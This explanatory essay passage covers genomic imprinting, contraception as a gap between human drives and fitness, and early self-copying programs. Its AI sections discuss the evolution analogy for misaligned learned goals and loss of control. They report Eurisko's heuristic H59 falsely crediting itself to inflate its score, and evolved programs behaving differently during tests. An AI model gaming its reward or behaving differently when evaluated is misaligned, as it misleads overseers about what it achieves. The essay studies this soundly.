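| *Igf2* | Mother | Normal |
| *Igf2r* | Mother | 140 |
| *Igf2r* | Father | Normal |
| Both | *Igf2* from father, *Igf2r* from mother | 73.8 |
| Both | Father | 61.5 |
| Both | Mother | 140 |

A mouse that inherits both deletions from its father is small, weighing less than half as much as one that inherits them from its mother.

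The deletions do not cancel out when both active copies are missing, and the mice weigh only 73.8% of normal. The receptor limits growth mainly by removing IGF-II, so losing it has little effect in a mouse that makes no IGF-II. These mice are still somewhat heavier than mice that lack only IGF-II, which weigh 61.5% of normal. This suggests that the receptor also slows growth in some other way.

The second deletion does restore survival. Most mice that lack only the receptor die around birth, probably of heart failure. Ludwig, Eggenschwiler and colleagues (1996), in *Mouse mutants lacking the type 2 IGF receptor (IGF2R) are rescued*, showed that mice without the receptor survive if they also lack IGF-II, so an excess of this growth factor kills the mice that lack only the receptor.

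The effects of a different pair of deletions do nearly cancel out. IGF-II stimulates growth mainly through another receptor, IGF1R. *Genetics of mouse growth* (Efstratiadis, 1998) reports that mice without IGF1R weigh about 45% of normal at birth and die immediately. Mice that lack both IGF1R and the receptor that removes IGF-II are born at about normal weight (109% in one set of crosses) and survive. IGF-II builds up in these mice and sustains their growth through the insulin receptor instead.

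Trivers reports that *Igf2r* eliminates about 70% of the IGF-II that a fetus makes, and regards such waste as a hallmark of conflict. Waste alone is weak evidence, because cells routinely make and destroy signalling molecules to control their levels. Stronger evidence is that the gene that promotes growth is active in the father's copy, while the gene that restrains it is active in the mother's. Efstratiadis adds that in chickens and frogs the receptor encoded by *Igf2r* only helps to sort digestive enzymes and does not bind IGF-II. The receptor's role in limiting growth therefore seems to have evolved later, in mammals, whose mothers feed their young through pregnancy.

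*Igf2* also affects the mother's body. The placenta releases hormones that make her less sensitive to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus. In *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function* (2023), researchers deleted *Igf2* in mice only from the hormone-producing cells of the placenta. The mothers did not develop the usual insulin resistance, and the fetuses were small and had low blood sugar. This is close to what the theory requires, because a gene from the father increases what the fetus gets from its mother.

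Errors in imprinting cause growth disorders in people. Sandovici, Georgopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *The imprinted Igf2-Igf2r axis is critical for matching placental microvasculature expansion*, describe two that involve the human version of *Igf2*. In some patients with Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, both copies of the gene are active. These patients grow too large and have a higher risk of tumours. In Silver-Russell syndrome, the gene can be less active than normal, and the fetus grows too little. Only a minority of people show imprinting of the human version of *Igf2r*, so the conflict over growth can't work exactly as it does in mice.

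### The same sequence, two behaviours

The silent copy of *Igf2* can still work if it is switched on. *Postnatal Survival of Mice with Maternal Duplication of Distal Chromosome 7* reports on mice that inherited a broken copy from their father, which would normally have made them dwarfs. They grew to about normal size when a change to a nearby control region switched on the copy from their mother.

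Selection can favour activity in one copy and silence in another with the same sequence, because a sequence passes through both sexes over the generations. In any generation, about half of its copies come from fathers. In the feeding example, a variant that always increased demand would gain 10 points when it came from a father and lose 5 when it came from a mother, an average gain of 2.5. A variant that increased demand only when it came from a father would gain 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 5. The conditional variant would therefore spread at the expense of the unconditional one.

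Selection thus builds a rule into the gene, such as "be active if inherited from the father", and every copy carries the whole rule. The two copies in a pup act differently because one came from the mother and the other from the father.

This complicates the information's-eye view. To predict which effects selection will favour from each copy, one has to know which parent it came from, because that determines which other animals are likely to have inherited copies from the same recent source. The information alone, being identical in the two copies, would lead one to expect the same effects from both. Haig's strategic gene, which consists of the physical copies that cause an effect and those that benefit from it, allows for the difference in origin.

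The chemical tag also holds information about the sex of the parent. Cells copy the tag as the body grows but erase it in the germline, so it doesn't form a lineage of its own. The DNA sequence does persist, and it contains the rule that uses the tag as an input.

### Conflict within a person's motives

Haig has suggested that the same conflict could affect how people and other animals feel and behave. An adult's choices also affect relatives, many of whom are related through only one parent. Trivers, who credits many of these ideas to Haig, even says that each of us has a maternal self and a paternal self.

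In one of his examples, a woman considers having a child with her mother's brother's son. A gene she got from her mother has a 1/4 chance of being in this cousin. The child would inherit an expected 1/2 copy of that gene through her and 1/8 through the cousin, or 5/8 in total. For a gene from her father, the total is only the usual 1/2. If inbreeding reduces the child's prospects by 5%, these values fall to about 0.59 for the gene from her mother and 0.475 for the gene from her father, compared with 0.5 for either if the man were unrelated. Selection could therefore favour attraction to the cousin through the genes from her mother and aversion through those from her father. With a cousin on her father's side, the effects would be reversed.

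Researchers have made mouse embryos that mix normal cells with cells whose chromosomes all come from fathers or all from mothers. Cells with only paternal chromosomes do well in the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger and other drives, but poorly in the neocortex, which is involved in planning and social behaviour. Cells with only maternal chromosomes do poorly in the hypothalamus. Trivers imagines an argument between a neocortex that cares about family and a hypothalamus that is hungry. But these experiments show where certain cells survive, which is only weak evidence about motives.

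Two genes, *Peg1* and *Peg3*, seem to provide more direct evidence, although a later study has weakened it. Both are active only when inherited from the father, and in early experiments female mice without a working copy took poor care of their pups. Female mice often live among sisters and other relatives on their mother's side. These relatives are less likely to share the genes a female inherited from her father, so the theory predicts that those genes will favour care for her own young. However, researchers who tested a different mutation in *Peg3* in 2016 found no defect in maternal care.

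Human evidence comes mostly from disorders. People with Prader-Willi syndrome lack the activity of several genes on chromosome 15 that normally work only when inherited from the father. As babies they suck weakly, which fits the idea that such genes increase demands on the mother. Later in childhood they develop an insatiable appetite, which the simple version of the theory does not predict. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* analyzes the syndrome using an extended version of the theory that allows for care by fathers as well as mothers.

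Even if the disorders fit the theory perfectly, they would show what happens when a gene's product is missing, not that a healthy person who feels torn is experiencing a conflict between genes. People can feel torn simply because both options have merits. The conflict might also have diminished over time. Haig has argued that genes from the two parents could evolve a limited reciprocity, in which each side moderates its effects and both avoid some of the waste from conflict, though Trivers describes this as only a theoretical possibility. The kinship theory gives a good reason to expect conflicting influences on social behaviour, but no one has yet shown that these influences produce conflicting motives in people.

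### Other explanations, and a fish with a placenta

Biologists have proposed at least thirteen explanations for imprinting. The main rival to the kinship theory is the coadaptation theory, developed by Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager. A mother and her young have to work well together, for instance in how she supplies milk and how they take it. If a pup silences the copy of a gene from its father, it uses the version it shares with its mother, and the two may fit together better. This explains genes that are active only when they come from the mother, but it explains genes like *Igf2* less well. Some genes are hard to assign to one theory. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* discusses one that restrains growth in pups and also affects how well their mothers feed them, which could reflect either conflict or cooperation.

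Another theory starts with genes that benefit one sex and harm the other. A father has survived and bred as a male, so his version of such a gene is more likely to suit a son. According to the genome defence theory, the tags originally silenced transposable elements. This theory explains where the machinery could have come from, but not why imprinted growth genes so often have opposite effects depending on which parent's copy is active.

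The kinship theory predicts imprinting mainly where an embryo can take food from its mother after fertilisation, because only then can the father's genes affect how much she gives. A hen puts all the food into an egg before the embryo can influence her. The evidence broadly fits this prediction. Imprinting occurs in placental mammals, marsupials and flowering plants, whose seeds take food from the parent plant. Biologists have not found it in the genes they have tested in birds and egg-laying mammals. But mammals with pregnancy all descend from a common ancestor, so they count as only one independent test of the theory.

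Placentas have evolved at least nine times in the Poeciliidae, the family of fish that includes guppies. In *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied one placental species, *Poeciliopsis prolifica*. The mother provides so much nourishment that her young weigh seven times as much at birth as the egg did. The researchers crossed two inbred lines in both directions and measured how much each parent's copy of a gene contributed to its activity. If the mother's copy is more active whichever line she comes from, the bias must depend on which parent the copy came from, not on a difference between the lines.

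They found 84 protein-coding genes with strong evidence of imprinting in the placenta, of which 55 were expressed more from the mother's copy and 29 more from the father's. Only 14 of the 84 also met the criteria in the embryo. One of the 84 is a fish version of *Grb10*, which is expressed more from the mother's copy, as it is in the mouse placenta. Two others are neighbours on the chromosome and have opposing effects, like *Igf2* and *Igf2r*. In mammals, one of them (*gcg*) makes a hormone that limits the flow of nutrients to the fetus, and the other (*dpp4*) makes an enzyme that inactivates this hormone. In the fish, *gcg* is expressed more from the mother's copy and *dpp4* more from the father's.

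This is the best new evidence for the kinship theory in years, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the two genes' effect on growth. They inferred what the genes do in the fish placenta from their roles in mammals. The coadaptation theory might also predict imprinting where mother and embryo exchange nutrients, and it would fit the finding that most of the genes are expressed more from the mother's copy.

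Other recent findings fit the kinship theory less well. *A comprehensive genome-wide scan for parent-of-origin expressed genes in the pig* (2026) notes that the set of imprinted genes differs between tissues and between species. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* (2024) objects that many genes remain imprinted at ages when parental care should no longer matter. Some of these genes could still affect dealings with relatives, but others may be imprinted only because they sit close to a gene whose imprinting matters. *Genomic Imprinting in Animals* (Belyakin and Singh, 2026) describes much more extensive imprinting in some insects, which have no placenta, than in mammals. Male mealybugs inactivate all the chromosomes they inherit from their father, and fungus gnats discard their father's X. The process shares features with imprinting in mammals, so the mechanism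 may be much older than the conflict over pregnancy.

Researchers could test the kinship theory further in the fish family. Placentas evolved separately in at least eight other lineages, and some species with placentas have close relatives without them. If the theory is right, imprinting should be common in the species with placentas and rare in those relatives.

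## Contraception, or people who do not serve their genes

In the earlier cases, genes or cells gained copies at the expense of the body they were in, or genes in one body had conflicting effects on it. With contraception, people get what they want, but nearly all of their genes leave fewer copies. About 85% of couples who have regular sex without contraception conceive within a year, compared with fewer than 1% of those using a hormonal implant. The desire for sex is the same in both groups, but in the second it rarely leads to children.

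### Drives that used to be enough

Genes influence behaviour by influencing how the brain develops. Ancestors who liked sex, looked for food, cared about their status and protected their children left more descendants than those who didn't, whatever they believed about heredity. Selection could therefore produce a desire for sex without a desire to pass on genes. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made this a principle of evolutionary psychology. A comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) describes people as "adaptation-executors", meaning that they act on drives that used to correlate with fitness rather than aiming at fitness itself.

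Selection would have had trouble giving people the aim itself. A brain can learn from the taste of a ripe fruit within seconds, but the effect of a choice on the number of one's grandchildren takes decades to appear. The genome would also have had to specify a concept that nobody formulated until the twentieth century. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) thinks genes could not reliably give every adult such an abstract goal, whatever environment they grew up in. As long as the simpler drives led to descendants anyway, a mutation that added the abstract goal would have helped its carriers little.

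Selection favoured wanting children and caring for them, as well as wanting sex, because an infant dies if nobody looks after it. People weighed these wishes against others long before modern contraceptives. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers do, because they have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers' children can work. Limiting births can even help spread the parents' genes, since a mother who raises three healthy children can end up with more grandchildren than one who bears eight and loses most of them.

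### Fertility today

The United Nations estimated world fertility at 2.25 children per woman in 2024, compared with about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself where few children die, and more than half of all countries are now below that. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024, up from a record low of 0.72 the year before. At that rate, a hundred people have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. Rates in much of Africa are still above 4, so the world's population is still growing, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Most people still want children, though 22% of respondents in a 2022 survey that Sotala cites neither had nor wanted any.

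Limiting births left people with fewer genetic descendants, at least among Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson used records of about 14,000 of these Swedes, and of their descendants, to test whether small families could be the better strategy for genes because the children went on to have more children themselves. People who had fewer children had more prosperous descendants across four generations, but those descendants did not have more children to make up the difference.

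### How long the gap can last

If people who want more children have more of them, and their children partly inherit the wish, selection should eventually raise fertility again. The Price equation gives a rough speed. Let z be the number of children a person has, so that w and z are the same number. Their covariance is then the variance in family size, V. If the next generation inherits a share h² of the differences (the heritability), the average rises in each generation by about

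h²V/w̄

With an average of 1.6 children, a variance of 1.6 and a heritability of 10%, the average rises by 0.1 children per generation. Getting back to 2.1 would take five generations, or about 150 years. With a heritability of 25%, it would take two generations. Heritability estimates from DNA are nearer 10%, and twin studies often give higher estimates.

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but they have changed. South Korean fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to below replacement in 1983, less than a generation later. Genes that raise fertility in one period may also do little in the next. In 2017, Felix Tropf and colleagues found that genetic influences on the number of children people have differ considerably between countries and birth cohorts.

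Evidence that selection favours wanting children, as opposed to having them, is indirect. Kinship studies in the United States have found a modest genetic influence on how many children young people expect to have. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that genetic variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers had fewer children and had them later. This is selection on fertility, but it may have little to do with how much people want a family. Selection favours any heritable trait that leads to more births under current conditions, whether that trait is a desire for children or a tendency to forget contraceptives.

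In some groups, culture can close the gap between people's drives and what would spread their genes faster. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, have large families, and most of their children stay in the community. Their population doubles about every 20 years. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that, because fertility runs in families, the world's population will grow larger than the UN forecasts. That seems likely if conditions settle. Until they do, the gap can last for many generations, because new conditions can reopen it faster than selection closes it.

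### Rebellion against the replicators

Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* in 1976 by writing that "we, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". He meant memes as well as genes. Some critics thought he was contradicting himself, since he also claimed that genes had built the brains we would use to rebel. He replied in the 1989 edition that genes influence behaviour only statistically, and that people already rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception.

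The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the remark into a theory of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He compares genes to engineers with a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to arrive, so the engineers can't steer around each rock and have to let the vehicle steer itself. Many animals are on what Stanovich calls a short leash, with fixed responses to particular stimuli. People also have a slower reasoning system on a long leash, with general goals such as staying safe and being liked. It can lead them to meet those goals in ways that leave no descendants. Stanovich holds that people should put their own goals first when these conflict with their genes' interest. He adds that people judge their inherited desires by beliefs they got from others, and that these beliefs need examining too, since some may be common only because they spread well.

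"Rebellion" suggests a struggle between genes and their carrier, which can blur two different situations. In contraception, the carrier's drives fail to serve the replicator's interest. If a person has one child instead of three, both alleles at every locus lose equally on average, so there is no selection inside the carrier and no stretch of DNA gains a copying advantage over the rest. The t haplotype, by contrast, gains copies by harming its carrier, and a mouse loses offspring to it even if the mouse's drives work perfectly.

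Childlessness can arise in either way. Dawkins suggested in 1976 that a gene for celibacy would soon disappear, but the idea of celibacy could spread if priests without families spent more time persuading the young. Someone who has no children because she would rather travel may be spreading nothing. The cases differ in whether anything gains copies because the person is childless.

### An argument about AI models

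In AI safety, contraception has become a standard example of how a trained system could end up with the wrong goals. Developers choose a score, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts a neural network to improve that score, so no one writes the network's behaviour by hand. In the analogy, evolution stands for this training, fitness for the score and people for the trained model. Contraception stands for the model's pursuit of something other than what its training rewarded.

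*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its best-known form. The paper concerns models that search through possible plans for ones that meet some objective. Training selects such a model because it scores well, but the model's own objective may only overlap with the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in those mazes would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully pursue the wrong target. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to people who choose not to have children. In a footnote, they call the biological comparison only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence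 proof.

Others have based larger claims on this analogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that technology, including contraception, broke the link between human behaviour and fitness in one fast burst, late in the growth of human intelligence. He expects something similar when AI systems become much more capable. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, use the analogy again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

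### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala rejects the first step, that evolution optimised people for fitness. He imagines a breeder who wants lighter moths and starts with 36 that have two "light" alleles, 48 with one and 16 with none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each light allele leaves an average of 45 copies and each dark allele 32.5. These numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, which measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this, arguing that under each of four definitions fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

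In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. When few bacteria make a toxin, those that make both it and its antidote have an advantage, because the toxin kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection removes it. Sotala thinks selection favoured a mixture of desires in people, including the desire for children, and that people still have them. He thinks this is a reason to be more hopeful about AI, since developers can keep rewarding the same thing.

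A reply below Sotala's essay accepts most of these facts. But the breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines fitness. In nature, dark moths become common in sooty towns because they survive and reproduce better there. Survival and reproduction explain all the reversals, so it is reasonable to say that the process selects for them, even though it has no goal.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, and a critic, the critic gives up the claim that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures. He still claims that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that tries to achieve another. Sotala's objection does not seem to refute this narrower claim, because it requires only a criterion of selection, and training has one too.

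### Whether large numbers mean success

Cannell thinks the example shows the opposite of what Yudkowsky takes from it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that we should judge the result by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, he estimates, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually turned animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that died out. Many individuals in every species fail to reproduce, so the existence of childless people proves little.

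Critics answered that selection changes how common a gene is relative to its rivals, which can rise even as the total number of copies falls. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to the whole species even if the species then dies out. Which organisms count as most successful also depends on the measure used. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life than people do.

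Cannell is right that the gap has not yet reduced human numbers. But those numbers grew mainly because people wanted food, health and living children, and got better at securing them, which tells us little about whether they wanted to spread their genes. Soares suggests testing this more directly by asking people whether they would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served their genes better, or would stop loving their children if the children no longer had genomes. Almost everyone would say no to both. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths, and even break the law, to father children by sperm donation, but the critic in the dialogue observes that few men are very interested in donating.

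### Whether training resembles evolution

The most serious objections concern the last step, from people to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution trained brains only indirectly, by shaping the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Each brain then learned from its own surroundings. By his rough estimate, a brain makes more than a billion small adjustments in the 20 years that evolution needs for one. A woman in Seoul today learned her desires in the city, not among foragers as her distant ancestors did, so she and they are the products of separate training runs. The difference between them is therefore weak evidence about how one trained model will behave when its situation changes.

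This is a good argument about brains, but the analogy still holds at the level of the genome. Human reward circuits evolved in one set of environments and now produce different results in another. It is less clear how much that reveals about AI. Peralice notes that genes specify only a starting structure and ways of learning, whereas training sets the connections of the finished network. Evolution's failure to encode a goal in the genome is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail to train one into a model.

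Developers also have more control. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares them to dog breeders, who choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Breeders have produced many breeds that rarely attack people unprovoked. Training can also give a model an accurate concept of what its developers want, which no genome contains. The essay concedes that a model with this concept may not act on it, and that very intelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better.

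Defenders reply that training, like evolution, rewards what a system does without specifying why it does it. A commenter on peralice's essay argues, without mentioning evolution, that a good score doesn't show how a system achieved it, so we can't infer much about the system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions without further study. Soares adds that a small mismatch can grow as a system gains more options, much as contraception gave people a new way to have sex without having children.

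Sotala and peralice both accept that a selected system can end up with goals other than the criterion of selection. They reject the stronger claim that the human case shows AI systems will by default depart from their training catastrophically. They are right to reject it, because human history is one example, and how far a system's goals diverge from the selection criterion depends on details that differ in AI.

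Developers can retrain a model in days or weeks, while selection on human fertility takes generations. But developers have to notice an error before they can correct it. If all the doors in a maze are red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well, and quick retraining in the same maze would not separate them. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately build a maze with a blue door if they suspect that colour might matter.

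## Early programs whose parts were copied: Tierra, Eurisko and classifier systems

Some early computer programs consisted of many pieces of code that competed to be copied or used. This makes them closer to the t haplotype than to contraception, where no gene gains copies at another's expense. The programs' designers could read every instruction, so they could often see exactly how a piece of code had gained. Sometimes it had gained by a private route, meaning a way to get copies or influence that did not depend on the success of the whole.

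### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to study evolution in something other than life on Earth. His *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copy themselves. Its memory, which he called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns to run. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to kill programs from the top of a queue. The oldest were generally killed first, but a program that made errors moved up the queue. Nobody scored the programs, so a program became common only by making copies faster than the reaper removed them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry contrasts this with a recent system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, but which versions have successors depends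 largely on benchmarks chosen by people.

Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it, so Ray designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerated such changes better. A jump in this language gave a short pattern instead of a numerical address, and the processor looked for the nearest matching pattern in memory, even outside the program's own boundary. A program could read and run another program's code but could not overwrite its memory.

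Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length from them and reserved that much memory. It then called a copying routine in its second half, which copied the instructions one at a time, and the copy received its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps. Within about 400,000 steps, one ancestor had filled the soup with some 375 programs. The simulator also introduced mutations, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

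A single mutation could turn the pattern that marked the copying routine into the pattern that marked the program's end. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But the offspring could still find the routine in a neighbouring program and run it there with its own processor. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. They did not damage their hosts, but competed with them for memory and had less to copy. When parasites became too common, few had a host within reach. Their failed calls counted as errors, and the reaper removed them. The numbers of hosts and parasites therefore rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

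Programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites came to dominate some runs. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs, the parasite soon died out. One 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance, although 14 others of the same length could not.

Some 80-instruction programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, its processor went on to run the code that measured the host's position and length, instead of returning to the parasite's code. From then on, the processor made copies of the host. Ray called these programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites extinct.

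The programs that remained in Tierra were closely related, which Ray considered a condition for cooperation to evolve, much as Hamilton's rule would suggest. Programs of 61 instructions took over, which could copy themselves only beside similar programs because they relied on neighbours passing control to one another. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two cooperators and capturing control as it passed.

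It is less clear whether the parasites harmed anything other than their competitors. Soups did not compete with each other, so there was no between-carrier selection for soups that worked well as a whole. Two communities died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, probably because hardly any program could still be copied accurately. Parasites helped by one measure, the number of host lengths that survived. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million steps. When he added a parasite, 15 survived for about as long.

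### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether self-copying programs could arise without a handwritten ancestor. They started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round they joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite either half, and split it again. They did not reward any program for what it did.

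In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. No self-copying program arose by itself in a language with only one kind of instruction, where the shortest one the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long. When they put one into the soup by hand, it often took over.

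In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revise part of this explanation. They tested programs for self-copying directly instead of waiting for a takeover. When programs interacted, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs at random took 29 million, but drawing them so that about half the bytes were instructions took 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copier. A takeover still requires it, because a self-copier that never interacts with another program has nowhere to put its copies.

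In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 areas, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers for three test inputs had up to a 100% chance of being chosen to interact, compared with 30% for other programs. However, it could spread only if it also copied itself.

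The first self-copiers to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying. They displaced programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a self-copier that needed only a few bytes took over. This left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew.

The recovery depended only partly on the reward for solving tasks. The compact self-copier also survived mutations better, so it took over even without that reward, though more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction it relied on, a different compact self-copier replaced the early ones, but did so consistently only when solving tasks was rewarded. In another version of the experiment, the system copied the programs automatically, and they solved more of the harder tasks because they could use all their bytes for calculation.

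The researchers also reduced a successful program's chance of interacting if it took many steps to solve its task. In a minority of runs, programs then evolved to stop early during tests but not during interactions. This was possible because one storage location always held zero at the start of an interaction, but in a test it held the input, which was usually not zero. Although these programs still gave the right answers, the experiment shows that selection can make use of an accidental difference between tests and other conditions.

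### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics, which gained by receiving credit, whereas programs in Tierra gained by being copied. One heuristic was to try generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko could also apply heuristics to other heuristics to produce new ones.

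Eurisko kept a record for each heuristic and concept, which included its creator and a score from 0 to 1,000, called Worth, that was meant to reflect how useful it had been. At first every record named Lenat as the creator, but over time more and more named a heuristic instead, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Other things being equal, Eurisko was more likely to run heuristics with higher Worth, and a record of success could prompt it to make variants of a heuristic.

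Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Nobody could see why until close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Later versions differ slightly. A LessWrong summary, for example, describes a heuristic that named itself as the creator of other heuristics.

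Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A genome has no equally secure place for the genes that build the machinery of meiosis, because they are in the same genome as any distorter.

H59's name appeared in more and more records, but the heuristic gained influence rather than copies, unlike the t haplotype, which multiplies. Lenat tells the story in one paragraph and does not measure how much H59 harmed the system. It is still a clear example of the private route, because H59 raised its Worth, which was meant to measure useful discoveries, without making any.

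Another machine-made heuristic directed Eurisko to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

Eurisko also exploited loopholes that helped Lenat. It designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Under the 1981 rules, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This loophole helped Lenat win the tournament, as he wanted, whereas H59 exploited a loophole in his own measure of success. Lenat also removed bad heuristics each morning after Eurisko had run overnight, and he estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win.

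### Rules that bid and pay

Learning classifier systems assign credit more systematically. John Holland, the American scientist who pioneered genetic algorithms, developed classifier systems in the 1970s. A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the light is red, stop". A condition can leave out details so the rule applies in many situations.

Each rule has a numerical strength. When several rules apply, each bids part of its strength, and the highest bidder usually acts. It gives the amount it bid to the rule that acted before it, and it receives any reward that its own action brings. Over many trials, these transfers pass credit back to the rules that made a later success possible. Holland called this the bucket brigade. It was one answer to the problem of assigning credit when a long sequence of rules acts between rewards. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery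 Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addresses the same problem.

The genetic algorithm also uses strength to select rules. It copies strong rules, recombining their parts and adding random changes, and deletes weak ones. A rule that collects strength without improving the system's decisions can therefore gain control over those decisions and be copied.

An overgeneral rule, one that applies in situations where its action is wrong, can do this. Suppose situations A and B are equally common and the system can press left or right. Pressing left in A earns 1,000, pressing right in B earns 200, and a wrong press earns nothing. For simplicity, assume that every rule recommending the chosen action receives the full reward, that a rule's strength is the average reward it receives, and that bids are proportional to strength.

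| Rule | Payment in A | Payment in B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, press left | 1,000 | Does not apply | 1,000 |
| In B, press right | Does not apply | 200 | 200 |
| Always press left | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

In B, "always press left" outbids "in B, press right", so the system receives no reward there. The system averages 500 per trial, but it would average 600 without the overgeneral rule. If the genetic algorithm copies rules in proportion to their strength, it makes two and a half times as many copies of "always press left" as of "in B, press right", and the correct rule for B may eventually disappear.

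*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* calls strong overgeneral rules the Achilles' heel of strength-based systems. The problem in the example depends on the unequal rewards. If the correct action in B also earned 1,000, "in B, press right" would have a strength of 1,000 and would outbid "always press left" as soon as that rule had made a mistake. But designers can't always make rewards equal. *Strength or Accuracy?* shows that in non-trivial tasks with several steps, the value of a correct action varies with the situation, for instance because some situations are closer to the final reward.

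### Accuracy and ownership

Stewart Wilson's remedy was to stop using strength for two purposes. His *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995) introduced XCS, a system in which each rule predicts the payoff it will receive, and its chance of reproducing depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the example, "always press left" predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, so it has low fitness. The two specialised rules predict their payoffs exactly, so the one that earns 200 can be as fit as the one that earns 1,000.

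A rule such as "in B, press left" is also fit if it correctly predicts a payoff of zero. XCS keeps rules like this because they identify actions to avoid. Wilson also made rules breed only with others that apply in the same situation, so that rules for B would not compete with higher-payoff rules for A. XCS tends to evolve rules that are as general as possible while remaining accurate.

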